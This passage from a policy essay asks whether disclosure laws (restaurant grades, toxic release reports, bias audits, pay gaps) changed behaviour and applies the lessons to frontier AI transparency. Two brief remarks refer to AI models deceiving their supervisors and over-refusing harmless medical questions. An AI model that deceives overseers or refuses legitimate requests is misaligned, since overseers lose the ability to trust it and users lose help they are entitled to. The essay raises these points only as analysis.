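Jin and Leslie used five years of hospital records. Ho and colleagues extended these to cover 1983 to 2009 and added laboratory-confirmed cases. The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, spread across Southern California by contaminated eggs. The outbreak peaked in the mid-1990s and was already fading when Los Angeles County introduced grades. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles County, but by 41% in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades. When the researchers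 ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades, they found effects of about the same size there.

The original model also wrongly assumed that foodborne illness and other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. It used the other disorders as a second comparison because clean kitchens should not affect them. In the rest of Southern California, admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17%, while those for the other disorders rose by about 9%. The model's single trend was a fall of about 5%, which made an ordinary decline in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles look exceptional. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the model's estimate is that grades cut foodborne admissions by 24%. When Ho and colleagues gave each kind of illness its own trend, the estimate became a rise of 2%, which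 is effectively zero.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original comparison of Los Angeles with the whole of California, but conceded that the effect is insignificant when the comparison is with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is hard to reconcile with the data from Orange County, where the decline began two years before Los Angeles introduced the grades and was twice as steep as in Los Angeles in 1998.

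The grades may still have improved health. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note in a working-paper version that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so diners may well have rewarded an A. But without the health result, it is again unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from lenient grading. *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, and the Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York.

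More recent work in San Francisco suggests that the way hygiene scores are presented affects how customers and restaurants respond. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting the scores on the review site Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

### Pollution figures that companies report themselves

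The Toxics Release Inventory has the most impressive numbers of any disclosure law, but they are among the least reliable. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release. The law doesn't require them to release less, but reported releases fell by 58% between 1988 and 2005, according to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a critical review of such laws.

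Pressure from financial markets seemed to explain why companies cut their reported emissions. In *Information As Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. But a reported cut can be just a change in paperwork, and *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* cites research that found factories reduced releases on their own sites by passing the waste to other companies.

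The reporting threshold can make a reported improvement even more misleading. For example, a factory that must report once it uses 10,000 pounds of a solvent might use 10,500 pounds and release 2,000 one year, then use 9,900 pounds and release 1,900 the next. It would no longer have to file, so the public data would show its releases falling from 2,000 pounds to zero when they had fallen by only 5%. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

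*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors measured. It also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of real data, about 30% of numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, while the first digits of invented numbers tend to be more evenly spread. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the expected pattern. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that lead reporting later became more accurate.

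Even if the figures were accurate, the cause of the decline would be uncertain, because the inventory covered large polluters nationwide at once and other environmental laws were tightening at the same time. Reported releases have continued to fall and were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (2024). Companies had been reporting for decades by then, so other forces probably caused much of the recent decline, and similar forces may have contributed in the early years. A fall in pounds released also may not mean an equal fall in danger. Bui, who followed 199 oil refineries from 1988 to 2003, found that total releases and releases weighted by toxicity both declined substantially but in different patterns.

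*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that the inventory is not causing companies to pollute less, which is a stronger claim than these studies support. If up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts was an artifact of the threshold, real cuts could still explain some of the remaining 60% or more. The review also notes that some companies changed soon after the law passed, apparently because they had never added up what they were releasing.

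### Trans fat labels and new recipes

Partially hydrogenated oil was once a standard ingredient in cookies and margarine. It contains trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. From January 2006, American manufacturers had to print the grams of trans fat per serving on the packet. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from several countries and estimated that labeling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64%, but sodium by only 9%. Manufacturers could replace hydrogenated oil with other fats without most customers noticing, but people do notice missing salt.

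The trans fat estimate rests on only a few studies, and labels were not the only pressure. New York City began restricting trans fat in restaurants in 2007, and bad publicity had started earlier. American labels also rounded anything under half a gram down to zero, which gave manufacturers a reason to get just below that line. Still, independent blood measurements suggest that people ate less trans fat. *Levels of Plasma trans-Fatty Acids in Non-Hispanic White Adults in the United States in 2000 and 2009* (Vesper, Kuiper and colleagues, 2012) found that blood levels fell by 58%.

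### When disclosure works

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, argue that disclosure works when the information fits into decisions people already make, and when companies notice how people respond and have a reason to adapt. Their model case was Los Angeles, where restaurants post letter grades in their windows and diners see them while choosing where to eat. The doubts about whether the grades reduced illness weaken this example but not the book's reasoning.

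Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, think laws that require disclosure usually fail. In their view, lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people. But it requires ordinary people to read and understand far more than they have time for, and every new form competes for attention with the forms they already ignore. The paper's examples come mainly from loans, medical consent and consumer contracts.

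Ben-Shahar and Schneider look for the effect of disclosure among the people who receive it. The water study supports their view of these readers, since customers seem to have done little with the reports. Yet violations fell by a third, probably because having to write the reports changed what the utilities did.

The arguments and evidence suggest that disclosure is more likely to change a company's behavior when the measure is stable and comparable across companies, the audience can act on it, the company can afford the fix, and cheating carries a real risk of getting caught.

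| | **Comparable measure** | **Audience that can act** | **Affordable fix** | **Risk of being caught** | **Did behavior change?** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mine safety** | Citations under one federal law | Investors and executives | Yes, at some cost in output | High: two to four inspections a year | Yes |
| **Drinking water** | Violations of federal standards | Mainly the utility's own managers | Unknown | Moderate: utilities take the samples | Probably |
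| **Restaurant grades** | One scoring system, applied unevenly | Diners | Usually | High: about two inspections a year | Scores rose; health effect unproven |
| **Toxic releases** | Pounds, whatever the toxicity | Investors and campaigners | Varies by factory | Low | Less than reported |
| **Trans fat** | Grams per serving | Shoppers | Yes: other oils | High: any laboratory can test a packet | Yes |

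Nobody has tested these conditions by varying them one at a time, and with so few cases the pattern could be misleading. Having a binding safety rule already in place may matter as much. In the two cases with the best evidence, disclosure reinforced such a rule, because a mine citation or a water violation records that the company broke one. This fits the main conclusion of *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, that disclosure is most promising when it works through the law. The paper cites Proposition 65, a California law on warnings about toxic chemicals, whose listings led to new state and federal rules.

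### How AI models compare

Applying these conditions to AI is an analogy and not a measurement, since none of the studies above looked at AI developers.

AI disclosure most lacks a measure that can be compared across developers and over time. Inspectors from a single agency apply the same law to every American mine, but AI developers choose their own tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests also go out of date, whereas the grams of trans fat on a label can be compared from year to year. Error rates by demographic group on a fixed set of recordings or photographs would be more comparable, as would counts of serious incidents, which the state laws define in nearly the same way for every company. But incident reports go to officials and not to the public, and developers will usually have to detect the incidents themselves.

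Customers have little reason to act on catastrophic risk, and a company without publicly traded shares can't see its share price fall, as mining companies' did after a danger notice. The water study is more encouraging because utilities improved without much outside pressure. Writing the report may similarly get the attention of an AI company's managers. But a water manager knows which level of bacteria counts as a failure, while SB 53 lets the developer decide what counts as one. The vetoed SB 1047 was closer to the mining rule in one respect, because it would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly statement.

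If disclosure works for AI as it did for food, it should have more effect on problems that filters or extra data can solve than on a tendency to deceive supervisors, which may be hard to fix, as salt was in food, or may have no fix. An easy fix can also cause harm elsewhere. Baker and colleagues checked whether water utilities had killed more bacteria by adding more disinfectant, which can leave carcinogenic by-products, and found no sign that they had. An evaluation of an AI disclosure law would need a similar check, for example on whether models had begun to refuse harmless medical questions.

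False disclosures about AI models are harder to catch than false trans fat labels but easier to catch than false reports of toxic releases. Anyone with access to a released model can test how often it gives biased or dangerous answers, much as a laboratory can test a cookie. But outsiders usually can't switch off the safeguards to see what the model could do without them, and they can't observe a model that the company uses only internally. For those facts, readers depend on the developer, as they do on a factory that estimates its own emissions. A developer can also stay below a reporting threshold, for example by training a model with just under 10²⁶ operations. Fewer models would then need a report, without any gain in safety.

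Researchers will also struggle to find out whether the AI laws worked. The mining study could compare mines covered by the rule with thousands that weren't. Only a few companies train frontier models, and most of them sell in California, New York and Europe, so hardly any comparable developer will be exempt. The outcome that matters most is also rare. Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and even there a single outbreak could make it look as if there had been a 20% improvement. Ten years would most likely pass without an AI catastrophe whether a law halved the annual chance from 2% to 1% or had no effect.

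## Whether fairness disclosure reduces bias

Biased errors are much easier to count than AI catastrophes. If a service makes more errors on one group's faces, anyone with enough suitable photographs can measure the difference, publish the result and test again a year later to see whether the company fixed it.

### Face analysis before and after an audit

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The standard test photographs at the time showed mostly light-skinned people, so they assembled a new set from the portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (2018), reported each service's error rate by sex and skin type. All three services made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned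 men but misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| | **Darker-skinned women, 2017** | **Darker-skinned women, 2018** | **Lighter-skinned men, 2018** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
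| **Face++** | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| **IBM** | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| **Amazon** | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| **Kairos** | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies named in *Gender Shades* had released new versions, and the gap narrowed because the services became more accurate for the people they had served worst, without becoming less accurate for lighter-skinned men. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no publicity of this kind, still made about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the named companies had a year earlier. Since nobody had tested those two in 2017, they may have been even worse then and improved too.

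Some of the gains may have been specific to the test, because the companies knew which photographs the researchers had used. IBM itself had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of faces, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

The improvement did not extend to face analysis in general. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs for face matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. Matching is a different task, and most of the programs came from other developers, so this finding is consistent with the earlier one, but it suggests that one embarrassing audit had not led the whole industry to check its products.

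*Gender Shades* is good evidence that companies will rebuild a product after someone publishes its error rates, but only partial evidence for a disclosure mandate. Outsiders chose the test, the companies could not withhold their scores, and the findings made news partly because they were new. A company that reports under a mandate often chooses its own test, and its report may be one of hundreds. The services it tested also performed one narrow task with answers that were easy to check, and their makers could improve them by adding more varied photographs to the training data.

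### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, is a better test of a mandate. Since July 2023, it has required yearly independent audits of these tools for race and sex bias. Employers must post a summary of the results online, so applicants could in theory avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

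The main number in these audits is the impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but not to reach 0.8.

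Few employers published audit reports or the notices that tell applicants about the tool. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies use identical software, one can still avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than an interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer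 has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Both would be expected if employers mostly publish good results, though the study could not show how common selective publication was.

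*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found less favorable results in a larger collection of 116 audits posted by early November 2024, 53% of which had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more compatible with the earlier study's nine low ratios in 386 than it looks. That study's 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if the low ratios were scattered at random, about half of all reports of that length would contain at least one.

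The audits also had missing data, with 83% lacking the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, if another 30 applicants had left the question about sex blank and all were women the tool rejected, the women's true ratio would be 0.62 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like this one, and 28% if the people who left the question blank had the same mix of backgrounds as those who answered. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

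Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and one audit used scores from a random-number generator. Employers can also pool their data with other companies that use the same tool, and can combine different jobs. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the tool advances 60 white and 40 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the second, it advances 20 white and 36 Black applicants. The combined ratio is 0.95, which looks fair even though Black applicants for the first job were at a serious disadvantage. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

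The city did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

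The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department responsible for enforcement has gained money, staff and technical expertise under a new commissioner, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

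Nobody can yet say whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 audits for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and many didn't identify the version of the tool, so a better impact ratio could have come from a new model or a different set of applicants. The clearest sign of changed behavior is one employer's statement that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City. This would reduce biased decisions by software, but the recruiters who replaced it might be more or less biased. The law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for decisions that people make without such a tool.

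### When a bias result becomes evidence

Employers may have withheld their impact ratios because publishing them can help someone sue. American law prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude people of one race or sex, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify them as necessary for the job. This is called disparate impact. An impact ratio of 0.7 doesn't prove a violation, but it gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful initial evidence.

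Local Law 144 carries fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. If the city caught one in a hundred employers that posted nothing and imposed that maximum, not posting would cost an employer $5,475 on average. In 2023, a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle federal claims that its software had rejected older applicants. If posting a bad ratio raised the chance of a settlement that size by two percentage points, posting would cost $7,300 on average, and the employer would save money by breaking the law. These probabilities are invented, but they show how weak enforcement of a disclosure rule and strong enforcement of discrimination law can together discourage disclosure.

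The same fear can discourage a company from measuring bias at all, or from running any other test that may produce damaging evidence. Employers can reduce the risk by having lawyers direct the work, because communications with lawyers are often confidential. DLA Piper suggests such a "privileged review" of existing audits. The employer can then fix the problems the review finds without showing the findings to applicants.

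Developers face some of this risk too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a maker of hiring software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A developer that expects such claims has a reason to make its software fairer before selling it.

Weakening discrimination law could make employers more comfortable publishing a bad ratio, but it would also give them less reason to improve it. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring, and that the Trump administration is attacking it. A safe harbor, a rule protecting employers that publish honestly, is more promising. The protection could expire if the employer did not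 correct a serious disparity within, say, six months, which would preserve the incentive to fix the tool.

### A rule for hospital software

Hospitals are in some ways better placed than job applicants to use fairness information, because they employ specialists, buy expensive software and can question a supplier before signing a contract. HTI-1, a US federal rule issued in December 2023, was written for such users. It required developers of certified health-record software to give users details of any predictive tool they supplied with it, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The details covered how the developer had trained and tested the tool and what it had done to make it fair, but the rule set no minimum level of fairness.

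The requirement took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. That December, the same federal health-technology office proposed to "fully remove" it, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The proposal, called HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revise seven, including the one containing these "model card" requirements.

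The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason would carry more weight if hospitals had used the information for several years without benefit, but they had had it for less than one. A hospital may keep the same software much longer, so even a disclosure that strongly influenced its next purchase would have had little time to show an effect.

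Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised developers to leave their existing disclosures in place until the rule became final. The threat of repeal may already have weakened the incentive, because a developer that expects the requirement to disappear can complete the paperwork and postpone any costly work on the tool itself.

### Pay gaps and mortgage records

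Laws on equal pay offer better evidence of what companies do when they must disclose a figure about fairness. Since 2006, Denmark has required companies with at least 35 employees to give their staff pay statistics broken down by sex. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) compares companies just above the threshold with slightly smaller ones and finds that the law narrowed the pay gap by about two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier size.

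Britain went further in 2018 by making employers with at least 250 staff publish their gender pay gaps. Duchini, Simion and colleagues estimate in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* that this narrowed the gap by nearly a fifth in the affected companies.

In both countries the gap narrowed mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. A company that pays men £20 an hour and women £17 has a gap of 15%. If it pays the men £19.60 instead, the gap falls to about 13%, though the women's pay stays the same. The Danish companies saved on wages, but their workers became less productive, so profits hardly changed.

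Not every such law has had an effect. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) found no measurable change in the gap after Austria required companies to prepare pay reports for their employees. Employees had to keep the reports secret, which may have reduced the pressure on employers. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Danish companies didn't have to make their figures public either.

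An AI developer could close a published gap in the same unhelpful way. In the earlier speech-recognition example, it could equalize the error rates by making the system worse for speakers with familiar accents. A report that gave only the ratio between the groups' error rates would make the system look perfectly fair, but a disaggregated evaluation like *Gender Shades* would show the higher error rate for those speakers.

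Fairness data can help even when few customers read it, as American mortgage records show. Since 1975 the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act has required many lenders to report where they make loans. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used these records to show that local banks and savings institutions lent far more in white neighborhoods than in comparable Black ones. Congress expanded the law the next year, and lenders soon had to record each applicant's race, sex and income and whether they approved the loan. After the newspaper's investigation, the Justice Department examined the Atlanta lender Decatur Federal, which agreed in 1992 to pay $1 million to 48 Black applicants it had turned down.

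The new records showed that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants much more often than white ones, but not why. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) added data on applicants' debts, credit histories and properties. Lenders in the sample rejected about 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants, and a gap of about eight percentage points remained after accounting for the other differences. The original 18-point gap alone would therefore have led readers to overestimate the role of race, although credit histories did not explain the whole gap.

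It is hard to say how much the mortgage law itself reduced discrimination. The expanded rules took effect for most large lenders at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group like the smaller companies in Denmark, and regulators were also becoming stricter about fair lending. The Atlanta case does show how disclosure can lead to a penalty for a particular lender. That penalty depended on journalists who could analyze the records and a government department willing to act on their findings.

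### Why general-purpose models are harder

An error rate for a mortgage lender or a face-analysis service covers one kind of decision. A general-purpose model may rank job applicants for one customer and write bedtime stories for another, so no single score can show whether it is fair in both uses.

Removing bias from the model itself can also make it less useful. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of racially restrictive covenants, clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. A model that has learned to avoid racist language may be no good at helping people find and remove these clauses, though the same training might be sensible for a homework assistant.

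Tests tied to one use can reveal problems that a general test may miss. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested how language models matched résumés to job descriptions when the names on the résumés varied. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. This result is useful to an employer planning to screen résumés this way, but it doesn't show whether the models would treat patients or borrowers fairly.

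Even for a single use, reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. A hiring tool might assess 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 applicants are qualified, and in group B only 20 are, perhaps because fewer had access to the right training. The tool is equally accurate for both groups, selecting 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each.

| | **Group A** | **Group B** |
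|---|---|---|
| **Qualified applicants selected** | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| **Unqualified applicants selected** | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| **Share of all applicants selected** | 50% | 32% |
| **Share of selected applicants who are qualified** | 80% | 50% |

A developer could truthfully report that the tool has identical error rates for both groups, while a critic could truthfully report that group B's impact ratio is only 0.64. An employer might complain that the tool's recommendations are much less reliable for group B. Lowering group B's passing score until the tool selected 40 of its members would raise the impact ratio to 0.8, but the tool would then accept a larger share of group B's unqualified applicants than of group A's.

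Better engineering can reduce this conflict but usually can't remove it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a risk score can't have both equal reliability and balanced errors across groups unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same underlying rates. If a law lets developers choose their own fairness measure, they can therefore choose the one on which they do best. Requiring the counts in the first two rows of the table would be better, because readers could calculate all the other measures from them. However, employers often don't have those counts, because they rarely find out whether the people they rejected could have done the job.

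These difficulties may help explain why developers publish so little about bias, though they can't explain why they now publish less than before. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. Developers' reporting on bias was sparse and often superficial, and had become less common over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outsiders covered bias more thoroughly. In interviews, developers indicated that they tended to give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

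Smaller projects disclose even less. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Only about 17% of the cards had a filled-in limitations section, where the site's template asks for known biases, and about 15% had a filled-in evaluation section. Many of these models come from students and hobbyists, so the figures indicate how much publishers with few resources disclose when disclosure is optional. They provide little evidence about the largest companies.

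### Disclosing uses and tests instead of setting a target

Raman and colleagues accept that lawmakers can't write one fairness target for every use of a general-purpose model. They propose that companies instead disclose enough for others to find out where unfairness arises and who could correct it.

Under the proposal, the company that supplies the model would study how its training choices affect bias in the finished products, or release enough information for outsiders to do so. It would also disclose which businesses use the model. Those businesses would report what they use it for, which social groups their users belong to and how the product adapts its answers to each person. Companies could restrict sensitive details to auditors or officials. Suppliers wouldn't have to disclose their training data, since researchers don't yet know how to predict a product's fairness from it.

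The businesses would also run several kinds of test, because each misses different problems. Tests before release can prevent harm but depend on guesses about how people will use a product. Artificial examples, such as identical résumés with different names, can isolate one cause of bias, while real cases show how much that cause matters in practice. Company staff have less reason than outsiders to look for embarrassing results, but they can see private data. In 2024, for example, OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT answered people differently depending on their names, which required access to its users' conversations.

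New York City's experience supports one part of the proposal. If software suppliers had to tell the city which employers used their models for hiring, officials could compare that list with the published audits and question the listed employers that had posted none, instead of guessing why an employer had posted nothing. The list would have gaps, because a supplier may know that a bank pays for its model but not whether the bank uses it for hiring or customer service. The bank would have to report its use itself, and the city would still need to check that report.

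Another reason the proposal fits hiring less well is that it would have businesses disclose the social groups of their *users*. The users of a hiring tool are recruiters, but the people it may harm are the applicants. The same is true of software that helps a doctor choose a treatment or a bank approve a loan. A mandate based on the proposal should therefore cover everyone the system makes decisions about. Information about their social groups is difficult to collect, as the missing data in New York's audits show, and Raman and colleagues warn that records of who is gay or who lacks citizenship could expose people to surveillance.

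Raman and colleagues would base disclosure requirements on how serious a decision is, how many people it affects, whether they can avoid it and which groups suffer most. Lawmakers could easily make the mistake of borrowing the computing-power thresholds in frontier AI laws, which don't cover bias. The computing power used to train a model may be a rough guide to whether it could help with a cyberattack, but even a very simple formula can discriminate against thousands of borrowers. Raman and colleagues would also require less of small companies, because heavy paperwork could help the largest developers by driving out their competitors.

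The proposal's greatest weakness is that a business could disclose everything without changing anything. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, and their evidence that it can change products is a few cases, including *Actionable Auditing*. In that case, the audit named the companies and anyone could compare their scores. A collection of reports by different businesses about different uses would be much harder to summarize in a headline.

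Lawmakers could deal with this by setting targets for particular uses. Raman and colleagues object to targets for general-purpose models, but they recognize that laws about a specific field can set them. For hiring, Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even though any such number would be somewhat arbitrary. Employers could still reach the minimum in unhelpful ways, such as using the tool to select fewer people from the favored group, so officials would need to see the selection rates as well as the ratio. But an employer with a ratio of 0.6 would have to fix or abandon its tool, whereas under the present law it can publish the figure and keep using the tool.

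## What frontier developers have disclosed and changed

A company can disclose much more about a model without changing it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 25 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and 75 in May 2024, both times for the same model, Jurassic-2. By the second scoring, the company had given the index's researchers, who work at Stanford and other universities, far more information about the model.

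Much of the evidence about AI developers concerns changes in what they publish. Outsiders have a harder time seeing changes in how developers test and protect their models.

### Three years of transparency scores

Each point on the index represents one piece of information about a company's main model, such as the computing power used to train it or the results of its risk tests. For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched for public information about ten companies, which scored 37 on average. Six months later, they kept the same 100 criteria but asked companies to submit reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the 14 companies that did so averaged 58.

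On average, each company disclosed new information on about 17 criteria. Some of this took very little effort to provide. For example, several companies clarified that they had not used human workers to create training data. Companies may therefore stay silent on some subjects only because nobody has asked them a specific question, which is an argument for a mandate with a detailed list. The response was uneven, however, with OpenAI's score rising by only one point.

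In 2025 the average fell to just over 40, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports. Of the nine companies scored in both years, these seven lost points:

| **Company** | **Change in score, 2024 to 2025** | **Who compiled the 2025 information** |
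|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | −2 | The company |
| **Anthropic** | −5 | The researchers |
| **Google** | −6 | The company |
| **AI21 Labs** | −9 | The company |
| **OpenAI** | −14 | The company |
| **Meta** | −29 | The company |
| **Mistral** | −37 | The researchers |

These figures probably overstate the decline, because the researchers rewrote the criteria between the two editions. Of the 100 criteria, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

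The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

Some of the decline was real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The drop was smaller among the nine companies scored in both years, from nine submitting reports in 2024 to seven in 2025.

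Mistral and Anthropic were the two companies that stopped filling in their own reports, so the researchers had to rely on public information about them. That may explain part of the fall in Mistral's score, but Anthropic lost only five points under the same conditions. Meta lost 29 points even though it filled in its own report both times.

The index measures how much companies disclose, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is safe. Some of its criteria, such as water use and the pay of data workers, don't concern model safety, and a company can earn points for disclosing a bad result. IBM's score of 95, the highest so far, shows that IBM publishes a great deal. Wan and colleagues also found that companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models' risks but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

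Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, publicity alone will push the least open companies towards the average but won't push companies already there to disclose more.

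Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that did not. Most of the difference probably existed before the European Commission published the code in July 2025, because companies prepared their reports in May and June, though some added information later in the summer. More open companies may have been readier to sign.

### Late and missing reports

In 2025, two of the largest developers released important models without the documents outsiders expected. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its model card and technical report, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments to publish them.

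Google eventually published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that was detailed enough for Reed and colleagues to include in their study of biological and chemical tests. Google had therefore done a good deal of testing, but early users couldn't read about it. Without a report on Llama 4, readers can't easily tell whether Meta tested the model less or only wrote less about it.

SB 53 directly addresses late release reports by setting a deadline for them. If Google had faced such a deadline in early 2025, it might have published the same Gemini model card sooner, which would have helped readers without making the model any safer. Or it might have held the model back until the card was ready, which would have given its staff a little more time to act on the test results.

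### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

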